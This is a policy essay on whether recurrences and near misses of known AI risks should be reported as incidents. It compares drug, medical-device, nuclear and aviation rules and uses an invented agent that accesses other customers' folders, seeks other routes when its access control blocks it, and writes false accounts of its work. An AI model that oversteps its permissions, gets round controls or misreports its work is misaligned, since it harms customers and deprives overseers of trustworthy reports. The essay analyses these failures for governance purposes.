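# When the recurrence or near-occurrence of a known AI risk should be reported as an incident

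## Incidents, near misses and known risks

AI incident reporting means recording events in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm, and passing the record to someone outside the team that built or ran the system. The recipient may be a regulator, a public database or another developer. Aviation and pharmaceuticals have had such schemes for decades, and the European Union and some American states have now written reporting duties for developers of the most capable AI models.

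Supporters often defend incident reporting duties as a means of discovery. Testers can look only for failures they think of, and real use reveals others. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists finding new risks as one use of incident reports. Discovery alone gives little reason to report an event that the developer had foreseen, described and guarded against. But foreseen failures recur, sometimes after the developer has declared them resolved, and somebody then has to decide whether to tell an authority.

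### What reporting is for

According to Wei and Heim, incident reports aid discovery and help prevent repeats of past harms, check whether safeguards work, and estimate risk, for instance for insurers.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argued for it on the grounds that companies kept making the same mistakes because the field had no collective memory of its failures. That argument applies to known risks as well as new ones. When a safeguard fails at one developer, another may be about to install the same safeguard, and a warning is equally useful to the second developer whether or not the first had foreseen the failure.

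Reports also correct estimates of risk. In *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), Perset and Aranda (2024) treat risk in the usual way, as a function of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences. A developer that calls a risk acceptable has judged both, and later events are evidence of whether it judged correctly. But a count of events is not enough to revise that judgement, because ten repeats in a thousand runs indicate a much higher probability than ten in a billion. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Chen, Chhun and colleagues (2026) point out that people cannot measure risk from an incident database unless they also know how widespread the systems are and what share of incidents is reported. Their main case study is self-driving cars, where mandatory reports make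 it possible to calculate the rate of incidents per distance travelled.

Reports also help an authority hold developers to their promises. Wei and Heim cite Kesari (2023), who studied American laws that require companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average under such laws, possibly because companies took fewer risks. Some of the laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, presumably because a thief cannot read it, so companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. A rule that excuses AI developers from reporting known risks that have safeguards could similarly exempt cases in which the safeguard has already failed.

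Learning and accountability are hard to combine in one reporting scheme. People volunteer less information when a report may lead to a fine, and Wei and Heim found that systems that pursue both goals are rare.

### Notification, internal records and voluntary sharing

A notification is a report that a developer must send to a public authority within a set time. It differs from an internal record, which stays with the developer, and from voluntary sharing, where the developer or its staff choose what to pass on.

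Internal records take little effort to keep and can be complete. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can use to meet duties under the EU AI Act. The chapter notes that information about the run-up to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer becomes aware of the incident, so signatories commit to tracking it beforehand. But nobody outside the developer has reason to read an internal record, because an authority cannot ask about an event it has never heard of.

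Voluntary sharing has one celebrated success, the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. NASA runs it in place of the aviation regulator, removes names from the reports, and can promise people who report some protection from penalties. American railways copied the model, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, according to Wei and Heim, who doubt that AI developers would do much better under present competition. The public databases of AI incidents are also voluntary. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, examined two of them and found that neither offers any incentive to report. Four named individuals had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database. These databases depend heavily on press coverage, which seldom includes safeguards that fail quietly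 inside a company.

Mandatory reporting schemes are generally limited to severe harm, such as deaths in hospital, aircraft collisions and failures of medical devices. This is because a threshold set too low swamps the authority with reports of doubtful use, while a vague one lets companies argue that they don't have to report. A duty to notify therefore covers only a small share of events, and the hard choices are about which events that did little or no harm to include.

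### Hazard, incident, near miss, mitigation

Perset and Aranda set out the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legally protected rights, or to the environment, communities or property. The definition of an AI hazard has the same form, except that the event need only be one that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The two differ in whether the risk has materialised, meaning that it has turned into actual harm.

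The glossary of the European Commission's chapter defines a near miss as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". "Serious incident" is the EU AI Act's term for the events that providers must report, and it requires harm. The definition of a near miss does not specify how close to harm the situation must come, which is difficult to decide.

Definitions differ on whether a near miss is an incident. The OECD classes near misses as hazards, while the AI Incident Database has always included near harm as well as harm, and Wei and Heim call both kinds of event incidents. Wei and Heim use "hazard" for an earlier stage, a condition of the system such as a flaw in a filter. When that condition is exposed to the outside world, it produces what they call a "situation", which can lead to a near miss or a harm event. A law that uses the word "incident"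 without defining it therefore leaves it unclear whether near misses must be reported.

This choice matters because most of the evidence comes from events that do no harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. Yet Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI like those in mature high-risk industries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

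A mitigation is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of a harm. Examples include filtering a model's output, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and securing its files against theft. The European Commission's glossary also includes governance mitigations, such as incident reporting. Developers usually arrange several mitigations in series, each called a barrier, so that an event must get past all of them before it does harm.

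### A developer with a known problem

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Before release, the developer publishes a system card. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes system cards and similar documents as aiming to make a system's limits and known failure modes visible to others. According to the card, the agent tries to act outside its permissions in about 2 of every 10,000 tasks, for example by opening another customer's folder.

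The card also explains that the developer went ahead because three successive barriers stop these attempts. First, an access control blocks any command that the agent's permissions do not cover. If a forbidden command gets through, a program that monitors the agent's commands halts the task. The third barrier is a network filter that keeps the agent's workspace from reaching outside systems. The developer, the card and the figures are all invented.

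Some arithmetic shows what the barriers contribute. At one million tasks a week, the agent makes about 200 forbidden attempts a week. Let each barrier miss 1 in 100 of the attempts that reach it, and let the three fail independently of one another. The expected number of attempts that pass all three is then

200 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0002 a week,

or roughly one in a century. Now let a software update switch off the access control without anyone noticing. Two barriers remain, the expected number rises to 200 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.02 a week, and the developer should expect an escape about once a year. The agent still misbehaves in 2 tasks out of 10,000, exactly as the card states, but the danger has grown a hundredfold. (Real barriers tend to share weaknesses, so the figure of one in a century would be too hopeful even before the update.)

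### Whether a risk is new, and whether it is under control

People who discuss reporting often confuse whether a risk is new with whether it is under control. Answering the first question means comparing the event with a baseline document, here the system card. Answering the second means comparing it with the reasons the developer gave for thinking the risk acceptable. The answers can combine in four ways.

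| Risk | Event at the invented developer | Case for notification |
|---|---|---|
| New, under control | The agent writes a false account of its work, a behaviour absent from the card. The monitor catches it before the customer sees it. | Moderate: others may want to know of the behaviour, but there is little urgency. |
| New, not under control | False accounts reach customers for weeks, and one customer deletes vital records in reliance on them. | Strong on every purpose of reporting. |
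| Known, under control | The access control refuses one of the week's 200 forbidden attempts. | Weak: the report would repeat the card. |
| Known, no longer under control | The access control is off. A forbidden command gets past the monitor too, and only the network filter stops it. | Disputed. |

Both sides of the dispute over the last row have reasonable arguments. The case against reporting is that the event matches a behaviour the card describes, it harmed nobody, and a barrier stopped it as intended. An authority that receives many reports of this sort may overlook one about a new problem. A developer could reasonably add that it has already disclosed the problem, and that a duty to report every recurrence would penalise developers for being candid.

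But the card contained two claims: that the agent sometimes tries to exceed its permissions, and that three barriers stop it. The event is consistent with the first claim but shows that the second is out of date. A regulator or customer who relies on the card will still believe there are three barriers when there are two. Reporting the event would add little to discovery, though how the access control failed may be instructive. A report would do much more for the other purposes, because it would warn developers with a similar access control, show that the estimate of risk needs to be revised by a factor of a hundred, and reveal that the developer has not kept to the arrangement it used to justify the release. An exemption for known risks is therefore easy to defend only if discovery is the sole reason for reporting.

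This does not establish that the developer must notify. Promptly correcting the card might serve some of these purposes just as well. Control is also a matter of degree, and losing one of three barriers is bad but less serious than losing all three. Any requirement to report the event in the last row needs a justification beyond its resemblance to an earlier event.

### One incident or many

Sidhu and colleagues list this question as an open problem: "when the same failure recurs, should repeat occurrences count as one incident or many?" The invented developer could record 200 incidents a week if it counted each occurrence separately, but if it counted them all as one, a single entry made in the first week could also cover the later attempt that gets past two barriers.

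In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) consider whether each misidentification by the facial recognition systems that Israeli security forces deployed at Palestinian checkpoints would be a separate incident if reported. They introduce the "variant", a further incident with the same causes, similar harms and the same system as a known one. Editors of the AI Incident Database file variants under the original incident because they could not process thousands of near-identical cases one by one. That is a sound reason for an archive, but the number and timing of the variants may be the most useful information in the file for an authority that wants to know whether a safeguard still works.

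Other ways of grouping incidents give different results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) puts incidents into one failure mode when the same concrete mitigation could detect or prevent them. By that test, the attempt that gets past a failed access control arguably belongs in a different group from the attempts that a working control blocks, because the remedy is to repair the control. The variant rule would probably keep them together, because the agent's behaviour and the system are the same whether or not the control works. The European Commission's chapter lets signatories include similar serious incidents in the report on the first, provided that they occur within its reporting timelines. The OECD uses the phrase "series of events", Perset and Aranda explain, because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one.

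Incidents can also be overcounted. The OECD's monitor groups news articles over a four-day window, but articles about one event often appear months apart. The monitor can therefore split a single incident across several entries, as *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns, and a late article can look like a recurrence. Telling the two apart, or deciding that a new event repeats an old failure, requires a description of the earlier failure, and a developer can write that description broadly enough to cover almost anything.

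## What makes a risk already known

A known risk is one that the developer had identified and written down before the event, together with an account of what keeps it acceptable. This definition leaves open which document the event should be compared with (the baseline document), by what date the risk must have been recorded, and how detailed the description must be. A description that is too vague would match every event. The definition also relies on the developer's knowledge, although a regulator or the public may know much less.

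Suppose an engineer at the invented developer notes in a test log in February that the agent can open another customer's folder. The system card published in March warns only of "unintended actions". In June the agent opens another customer's folder, and in July the developer publishes a corrected card with the details. The engineer knew of the risk before June, but a customer who read the card in May knew only that the agent might take unintended actions. If the July card counts as the baseline, the developer can make any event a known risk by describing it afterwards. A rule that exempts known risks therefore has to specify which document determines what was known, and the date of that document.

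*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case of unequal knowledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned publicly about biosecurity risks from advanced AI, but when the paper was written, the company had not released the internal studies behind his warning. The public knew what kind of harm to fear but knew much less about it than Anthropic did.

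### Three levels of detail

A developer can describe the same risk in the agent at three levels.

| What the developer has written down | Entry in the invented system card | What a later event could still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of harm | The agent may take unintended actions that affect customers' data. | How it happens, how often and how badly |
| The mechanism | When a task stalls for want of a file, the agent looks for one in folders outside its permissions. | That it happens more often, or does more damage, than anyone assumed |
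| Frequency and severity | This happens in about 2 of every 10,000 tasks. At worst the agent reads one file and changes nothing. | A departure from either figure |

Naming a harm takes almost no work. Describing its mechanism takes more, but the description lets engineers choose a barrier and helps outsiders judge whether a new event is the same failure. Even with that description, a developer that has estimated neither the probability nor the severity of the harm has no basis for calling the risk acceptable. The developer in the hypothetical example could not have used a warning about unintended actions to work out how often an attempt would get past its barriers.

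### Unexpected reactions to drugs

Drug regulators have the most developed rules on this question. ICH, which harmonises technical requirements for medicines across countries, set the standard for clinical trials in its guideline E2A, *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995). Companies must quickly report suspected reactions that are both serious and unexpected. A reaction is unexpected if its "nature or severity" does not fit the product information. For a drug not yet on the market, the product information is the investigator's brochure, where the company lists the drug's known risks for the doctors running its trials. The American rule, 21 CFR 312.32, uses the same test, and eCFR's *IND safety reporting* gives its text as of July 2026. (An IND is an application to test an unapproved drug on people.) Both allow 15 days for most reports and 7 for unexpected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening.

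Under E2A, whether a reaction is expected depends on what people have observed before, so the first case of liver damage is unexpected even if a pharmacologist foresaw it from the way the drug works. The American rule also treats a reaction as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only as something that happens with drugs of the same type as the one on trial. ICH does not explain why it relies on observation, but a prediction usually gives little idea of how often patients will suffer the reaction or how ill it will make them.

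After its first report of a reaction, the company must keep reporting each further occurrence quickly until it amends the source document. Otherwise it could stop reporting while doctors were still reading a brochure that omits the reaction. Each American report must also list the company's earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new one in light of them.

A known reaction also counts as unexpected if it occurs in a more severe form. Under the American rule, if the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, then hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, is unexpected. E2A gives a similar example, in which fulminant hepatitis is unexpected if only hepatitis is listed. Severity matters because people rely on the brochure to make decisions. ICH notes that a serious reaction may lead a company to change the dose, the choice of patients, the monitoring or the consent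 forms. A doctor who expects raised enzymes may order blood tests and continue treatment, but might stop it if necrosis were possible. A patient's consent to the milder risk also doesn't cover necrosis.

Greater specificity has the same effect. A brochure that lists strokes in general does not cover inflammation of the brain's blood vessels or a stroke from a travelling blood clot, even if neither is worse than the strokes already on record, because different causes may call for different precautions.

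Once a drug is on sale, whether a reaction counts as expected depends on the local product labelling, under a revised guideline (ICH, 2025) that took effect in the EU in March 2026. The same reaction can therefore be expected in one country and unexpected in another. Companies also keep their own core safety information and call reactions missing from it "unlisted", which separates what the company knows from what it has told local doctors. Two defaults favour reporting. A company in doubt must treat the reaction as unexpected, and a fatal case of a listed reaction is unexpected unless the label states that the reaction can be fatal. ACRP's *Suspected Unexpected Serious Adverse Reaction (SUSAR)* shows that ICH's current guideline on good clinical practice uses nearly the same wording as the 1995 definition.

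### Devices and diagnostic tests

The EU Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 also requires side-effects to be quantified before they are exempt from individual reporting. Article 87, in the text on EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to report serious incidents individually, except for expected side-effects that are "clearly documented in the product information and quantified in the technical documentation". Manufacturers must still report significant increases in the exempted side-effects through trend reporting.

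The exception covers only side-effects. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Questions and Answers on vigilance terms and concepts* (2023), non-binding guidance that national regulators endorsed, defines a side-effect as an unwanted effect on the body from normal use of the device, such as an allergic reaction to nickel. Malfunctions do not count, so if a software error makes a device give the wrong dose and a patient is badly hurt, the manufacturer has to report it even if the error is well known. The guidance also requires the side-effect to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits, so a manufacturer cannot qualify for the exception just by measuring an intolerable risk.

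The manufacturer must report an event unless it can show within the reporting deadline that the event was an expected side-effect. An authority that learns of a case from a doctor or patient can reject the manufacturer's explanation and demand a report.

The same regulation contains a looser test of what a manufacturer foresaw. Manufacturers must normally report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 for a death or an "unanticipated" serious deterioration in someone's health. The Medical Device Coordination Group treats a deterioration as anticipated if the manufacturer considered it in its risk analysis and recorded it in the risk management report. The manufacturer must also have evidence that it used the analysis to reduce the risk as far as possible, or have warned users of the risk. It need not quantify the risk. It makes sense for the exemption to require more detail, because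 an error about the exemption can mean that the authority never receives an individual report, whereas an error under this test delays a report by five days.

Regulators found the line hard to draw. The European Commission's *Minutes* (2022) of a working group meeting mention "extensive discussions" of side-effects and how manufacturers should report the expected ones. The guidance is now in its second revision, but Kemp's *Updated MDCG 2023-3 Q&A on vigilance terms and concepts* lists only editorial changes, none to the question on side-effects. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), writing for the European Parliament's research service, describes a Commission proposal of December 2025 to simplify the device regulation itself. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the proposal would extend the reporting deadline for less grave incidents from 15 to 30 days. That would affect when incidents are reported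 but would not settle what counts as expected.

The companion law on diagnostic tests, *Regulation (EU) 2017/746* (2017), is a closer parallel to AI. It exempts "expected erroneous results" because even a good test sometimes misses a disease or detects one that is absent. The manufacturer must quantify these errors in both the technical file and the product information, which the laboratory buying the test can see. RAPS's *MDCG adds four questions to vigilance terms guidance* reports that the benefits of the test must again outweigh the errors.

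By analogy, the diagnostics rule could cover the invented agent's forbidden attempts, which occur in 2 of every 10,000 tasks, because the developer has measured and published that error rate. The rule would be harder to apply to the update that switched off the access control, because that is a malfunction and the card's description of the agent's usual behavior doesn't include it.

### Comparing one event with another

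The AI Incident Database offers a different test, which compares the new event with an earlier event instead of with a document. It calls the new event a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same systems as the earlier one. McGregor and colleagues were thinking partly of generative models such as GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion, which can produce thousands of similar incidents that nobody reports. Each variant gets its own number after that of the original incident, so variants can be grouped and still counted.

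The variant works best as a test of what is known when it is applied to causes, which are also the hardest part to establish. In the first days after an event, a developer usually knows what the agent did but not why. An agent may open the wrong folder because it is searching for a missing file or because it is following instructions that an attacker hid in a document, and the two cases may look identical. Article 87 deals with a similar difficulty by making the manufacturer investigate first. Finding the root cause is one of the grounds on which a manufacturer may, with an authority's agreement, send periodic summaries of similar incidents instead of individual reports.

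The definition of a variant is looser than the drug rules about severity, since hepatitis and fulminant hepatitis could count as "similar harms". It is strict about systems, so an incident with one company's model cannot be a variant of an incident with another's. It also requires that an incident has already happened. McGregor and colleagues call a harm that has yet to occur or come to light an "issue", so a predicted failure is a new incident the first time it does harm. The result is the same for drugs under E2A.

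An authority can use the variant test to tell whether a failure is the same one as before, but it still needs a baseline document to establish that the developer had told anyone about the failure and that the earlier description covered harm this severe.

### Four hard cases

Suppose the agent whose card warns of "unintended actions" deletes a customer's backups. Under a rule that required only that the developer had identified the risk, the card might be enough. Under the drug standard, the event is unexpected on two grounds, because it is both more specific and more severe than the warning. The card also fails the device standard because it gives no number. Such vague wording is common. Gailmard and colleagues observe that listed companies tend to disclose AI risks to investors in general terms, without technical detail.

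One laboratory may publish a detailed account of a failure that a second laboratory, whose card does not mention it, later encounters in its own model. The risk should count as new for the second laboratory even though the mechanism was public, because that laboratory had never explained what kept the risk acceptable in its own product. The American rule on classes of drugs supports this view. If AI developers had the duties of drug companies, which must promptly review the safety information they receive from any source, including scientific papers, the second laboratory could not excuse itself by saying that it had not read the account. ICH also requires a company that tests its drug against a competitor's to tell either the competitor or the regulator when a patient reacts badly to the competitor's drug.

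Some behaviours appear in real use after a developer has seen them only in evaluations, the tests it runs before and after release. Such a behaviour is more than a prediction, because the developer has observed it and knows the mechanism, but its frequency in real use is still unknown. Evaluators often design situations to provoke bad behaviour, and an agent that misbehaves in 3 of 100 staged tasks may do so far more or far less often with customers. ICH accepts that a reaction can be expected in one use of a drug and unexpected in another, for example after a single dose but not in long-term treatment. On that model, the first occurrence in real use would be unexpected unless the card had estimated a rate for real use. Only real use can show whether the behaviour persists outside the test, so the occurrence gives even the developer new information, though the developer might fairly complain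 that it gets no credit for having found the problem in testing.

The last case is a known risk in a more capable model. Suppose the new agent makes forbidden attempts at the old rate of 2 in 10,000, but looks for another way in when the access control blocks it, and reads hundreds of files instead of one. The attempts are as frequent as the old card reported but more severe, as fulminant hepatitis is more severe than hepatitis. The variant test would probably exclude this case too, because the system has changed.

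Developers can object that every update would then make every old risk new again and lead to too many trivial reports for the authority. ICH faced a similar problem with drugs that come in several forms, such as tablets and injections. It lets companies keep separate brochures, but recommends that they cross-reference a reportable reaction to one form in the files for all the others. To avoid missing anything, it accepts some needless reports, such as a report of vein inflammation from an injection reaching a country that is testing only the tablets. AI developers could perhaps avoid many needless reports by measuring a behaviour again in a new model before carrying its entry over to that model's card.

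### Whether numbers prevent vague warnings

If known risks are exempt from reporting, the easiest way to avoid reporting is to write warnings so broad that every later event fits one of them. Requiring each warning to include a number makes this harder, because a developer can't count "unintended actions" without first deciding what qualifies as one. Developers are then exempt only for the risks they have measured, and have to report any others when they materialise.

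A number can still mislead if it is too high. The invented developer could write that forbidden attempts occur in "up to 1 in 100" tasks when the true rate is 2 in 10,000, and the rate could then rise fiftyfold without contradicting the card. The requirement that a risk be acceptable discourages this, because an inflated figure makes a product harder to justify. The market also discourages it if customers can see the figure. Under the device regulation, the figure may be in a technical file that customers never read. The diagnostics regulation is better in this respect.

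A total can also hide a change in one kind of action. Suppose the card reports 20 unintended actions per 10,000 tasks, of which 18 are harmless slips, such as saving a file under the wrong name, and 2 are forbidden attempts. If the forbidden attempts double, the total rises from 20 to 22, which looks like a minor fluctuation. The number is useful only if it applies to a category as specific and as uniform in severity as the drug rules require.

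For rare and grave events, a developer may have no defensible estimate of how often they occur. If an event has probability *p* in each task, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent test tasks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this at 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so a developer that has run three million tests without an escape can say, with 95% confidence, only that escapes occur in fewer than about one task in a million. At a million tasks a week, that could still mean about one escape a week. To show that it should expect fewer than one a year, the developer would need about 156 million clean tests, under conditions close to those of real use. Even that would not be enough for deliberate misuse, because attackers change their methods and a newly published trick can raise the rate within a day.

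A quantification requirement would therefore usually leave the most serious risks outside the exemption, however carefully the developer had described them. That seems right, because the exemption would then mainly cover frequent, mild and well-measured failures, which are also the most likely to overwhelm an authority with reports.

The requirement does less to address who applies the test. Under the device rules, an authority can challenge a manufacturer because doctors and patients also send in reports. An AI developer may be the only party with access to the logs that show what its agent did. Unless staff, customers or outside researchers can also report, the developer alone decides whether an event matches a risk in its own card, and an authority may never learn of a decision it could dispute.

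## How close to harm an event must come

Most events that fit an entry in a baseline document do no harm, so a rule that covers near misses has to state how close to harm an event must come. The European Commission's definition of a near miss requires only that a serious incident could have happened. American nuclear regulators calculate how likely an accident was, given what had already gone wrong. American medical device makers have to judge whether a failure would be likely to hurt someone if it happened again.

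The invented agent shows how differently these tests sort the same events. To keep the figures readable, give it weaker barriers than before: the access control misses 1 forbidden attempt in 10, the monitor misses 1 in 10 of those that reach it, and the network filter misses 1 in 20. Assume that the three fail independently and that any attempt that passes all of them does serious harm. An attempt then leads to harm with probability

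0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

Out of 10,000 attempts, the developer should expect the following.

| How far the attempt gets | Attempts in 10,000 | Probability of harm, given the barriers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| The access control stops it | 9,000 | 0.0005 |
| It passes the access control and the monitor stops it | 900 | 0.005 |
| It passes both and the network filter stops it | 95 | 0.05 |
| It passes all three | 5 | 1 |

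An attempt that has passed two barriers is a hundred times as likely to do harm as one that has passed none.

### Whether harm could have followed

All 9,995 harmless attempts could have led to serious harm, because each would have if the remaining barriers had failed. The word "could" doesn't limit how many further failures a reader may imagine. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. Here the ratio is about 2,000 to 1, and a fourth barrier would increase it further even though the agent would be safer.

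Aviation safety teams can sort reports using Event Risk Classification, in which reviewers judge how severe an accident would have been if the event had escalated. Grimsey, a consultant at the aviation safety firm Baines Simmons, notes that if reviewers considered the worst credible accident, every event would get the highest severity rating. Reviewers therefore consider the most credible accident instead. An AI developer could do the same. If an agent that can edit files opens the wrong folder, the most credible result may be that it reads someone's invoices, even though almost any such agent could conceivably destroy a hospital's records.

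This test needs no data and takes little time, so it suits internal records. If it were used to trigger reports, the 95 attempts that only the last barrier stopped would be hard to find among 9,900 others.

### How probable harm was, given the event

In 1978 a review committee advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to analyse potentially serious sequences of failures as they appeared at power plants. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004). A precursor is an event that takes a plant part of the way to reactor core damage.

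The programme's main measure is the conditional core damage probability, the probability of core damage given that a particular event has occurred. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and work out how probable the remaining steps to an accident were. They don't take the core's survival as given, because the answer would then always be zero. NRC (1999) describes this as mapping the observed failures onto accident sequences in a risk model. The last column of the table above does the same for the agent.

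NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how the NRC screens event reports from plant operators. A contractor, the Idaho National Laboratory, fully reviews 100 to 200 of them a year. This first screening uses qualitative criteria and removes about 85% of all reports. NRC analysts examine the rest, and for difficult cases they change a computer model of the plant to match what happened.

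If an event that could start an accident occurs, such as a loss of outside power, analysts calculate the conditional probability of core damage. If equipment was out of order but no such event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. A dangerous fault can therefore count as a precursor even if no emergency required the faulty equipment.

On either measure, the threshold for a precursor is generally one in a million (10⁻⁶). According to NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, an "important" precursor reaches 10⁻⁴, and a "significant" one reaches 10⁻³ and is reported to Congress. For events that could start an accident, the threshold can be higher than 10⁻⁶, depending on the plant. Since 1988 this higher threshold has excluded simple reactor shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked. These shutdowns resemble the 9,000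 attempts that the agent's access control stops.

At the Catawba plant in 1996, electrical faults during a storm cut off outside power, and one of two emergency generators failed to supply its circuits for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC estimated the conditional probability of core damage at 2 in 1,000. Its estimate for Davis-Besse in 2002 was 6 in 1,000, but that covered several faults discovered on different dates, including damage to the lid of the reactor vessel and an emergency sump that might have clogged.

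NRC analysts assess overlapping faults together because separate assessments can understate the danger. If only the agent's access control or only the monitor is broken, an attempt does harm with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If both are broken at once, the probability is 0.05, so a developer that assessed each fault separately would miss a tenfold increase.

AI regulators can copy the nuclear programme only in part, because all its calculations concern the same outcome, core damage, and so need only one scale of probabilities. AI harms vary much more, and a 5% chance that an agent reads an invoice matters less than a 0.1% chance that it disables a hospital. EU aviation law deals with this by scoring severity separately from closeness to an accident. Under the scheme described in *The common European risk classification scheme*, by the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), an event that could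 have killed more than a hundred people may be rated high risk, while an event equally close to an accident that could have caused only minor injuries is rated low risk.

The other feature is that operators have usually reported an event before the NRC's analysts calculate anything, and the programme allows time for engineering studies. In a separate programme, the NRC assesses an event more quickly, within several days of hearing of it, to decide how closely to inspect the plant. Requiring an AI developer to calculate a conditional probability before deciding whether to report an event would therefore reverse the order used in nuclear regulation.

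### Whether a repeat would be likely to do harm

Under part 803 of title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, manufacturers have 30 days to report a device malfunction if a recurrence in the same device or a similar one they sell would be "likely to cause or contribute to" a death or serious injury (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, text as of June 2026). This applies even if the first malfunction hurt nobody.

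A device malfunctions when it fails to meet its specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and its specifications include every claim on its label. If a system card counted as a label, the failure of the agent's access control would be a malfunction, because the card claims that the control blocks forbidden commands.

In its guidance for manufacturers, the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, presumes that a malfunction will recur. The manufacturer therefore has to judge only what a recurrence would do. The FDA interprets "likely" harm broadly. A report is due if the chance of death or serious injury from a recurrence is "not remote", or if the malfunction stops the device from performing its essential function and this could contribute to a serious injury. A fault that technicians can correct in routine maintenance is still reportable if its recurrence would be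 dangerous.

A medical device manufacturer cannot stop reporting a malfunction just because it is already well known. Once a malfunction has contributed to a death or serious injury, the FDA presumes that it is likely to do so again, and the manufacturer must report further occurrences even if they harm nobody. The presumption lasts until two years pass without another death or serious injury from the same malfunction, or until the manufacturer has valid data showing that the chance of another is remote. A manufacturer that wants to stop sooner can apply for an exemption but must continue to report until the FDA grants it.

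The FDA's test keeps a manufacturer from dismissing an event just because it happened to cause no harm. Suppose the access control, the monitor and the filter all miss a command to delete a folder, and the folder happens to be empty. Under a rule like the FDA's, the developer would have to consider what the same command would do to other customers, whose folders probably contain files.

"Remote" is still vague. Few people would call a probability of 0.05 remote when the result is a serious injury, but a developer could argue that 0.0005 is. The FDA sets no numerical threshold. It lets a person qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor or biomedical engineer, conclude that a malfunction would not be likely to cause serious harm, and the manufacturer must keep the information behind that conclusion on file. A similar rule for AI would have to specify who was qualified to judge.

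The wording also refers to one recurrence, though there may be many. If each repeat independently has a 5% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in *n* repeats is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which first exceeds 50% at *n* = 14. Event Risk Classification has the same limitation. According to training material from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, the score measures the risk in one event and excludes the risk from all similar events. A change in how often events occur therefore needs a separate test.

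### A barrier that held, or luck

The network filter works as described in the system card when it stops a forbidden command. If a command gets past all three barriers and the folder it reaches happens to be empty, the customer is also unharmed, but no safeguard the developer built prevented the harm.

The first event is some evidence that mitigation works, although it also shows that two barriers failed. One stop shows very little, but if the filter stopped about 60 commands in a row without a miss, the developer could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 20 commands of that kind. Empty folders, however many, provide no evidence about the filter, and the developer cannot control whether the next folder is empty.

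Improvised rescues fall between the two. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled much of its safety equipment, and workers used spare parts and alternative pumps to protect the core. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* notes that nobody had required the plant to stock those parts, that the alternative pumps were tested less than safety equipment, and that a single mistake could have used up the little time available. In 1982 the NRC estimated a 39% chance of core damage if another fire disabled as much equipment. The workers were skilled, but the same resources might not be available in another fire.

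The EU aviation scheme gives luck a little credit for preventing accidents. A reviewer adds the weight of the barrier that stopped the event to the weights of the barriers that still stood between the event and an accident. The design of aircraft and equipment has a weight of 5, warning systems 3, and a last-moment recovery 1. Luck, which the scheme calls "providence", falls under final protections, which also have a weight of 1. The total converts to a score from 0 to 9, and a low score means the event came close to an accident.

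Suppose two large airliners were at risk of colliding. If planning before the flight removed the danger and every later barrier was intact, the event scores 6, which is low risk. If a last-moment manoeuvre prevented the collision and only the final protections remained, it scores 1, which is high risk. Under the scheme, reviewers adding up risk across many events give the second event 100,000 times the weight of the first.

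Exempting all of the agent's blocked attempts from reporting would therefore be too broad. The access control stopped 9,000 attempts, which is mostly evidence that it works, and two more barriers stood behind it each time. The filter stopped another 95, but if it had missed any of them, only luck could have prevented harm.

### Tests, breaches and harm out of sight

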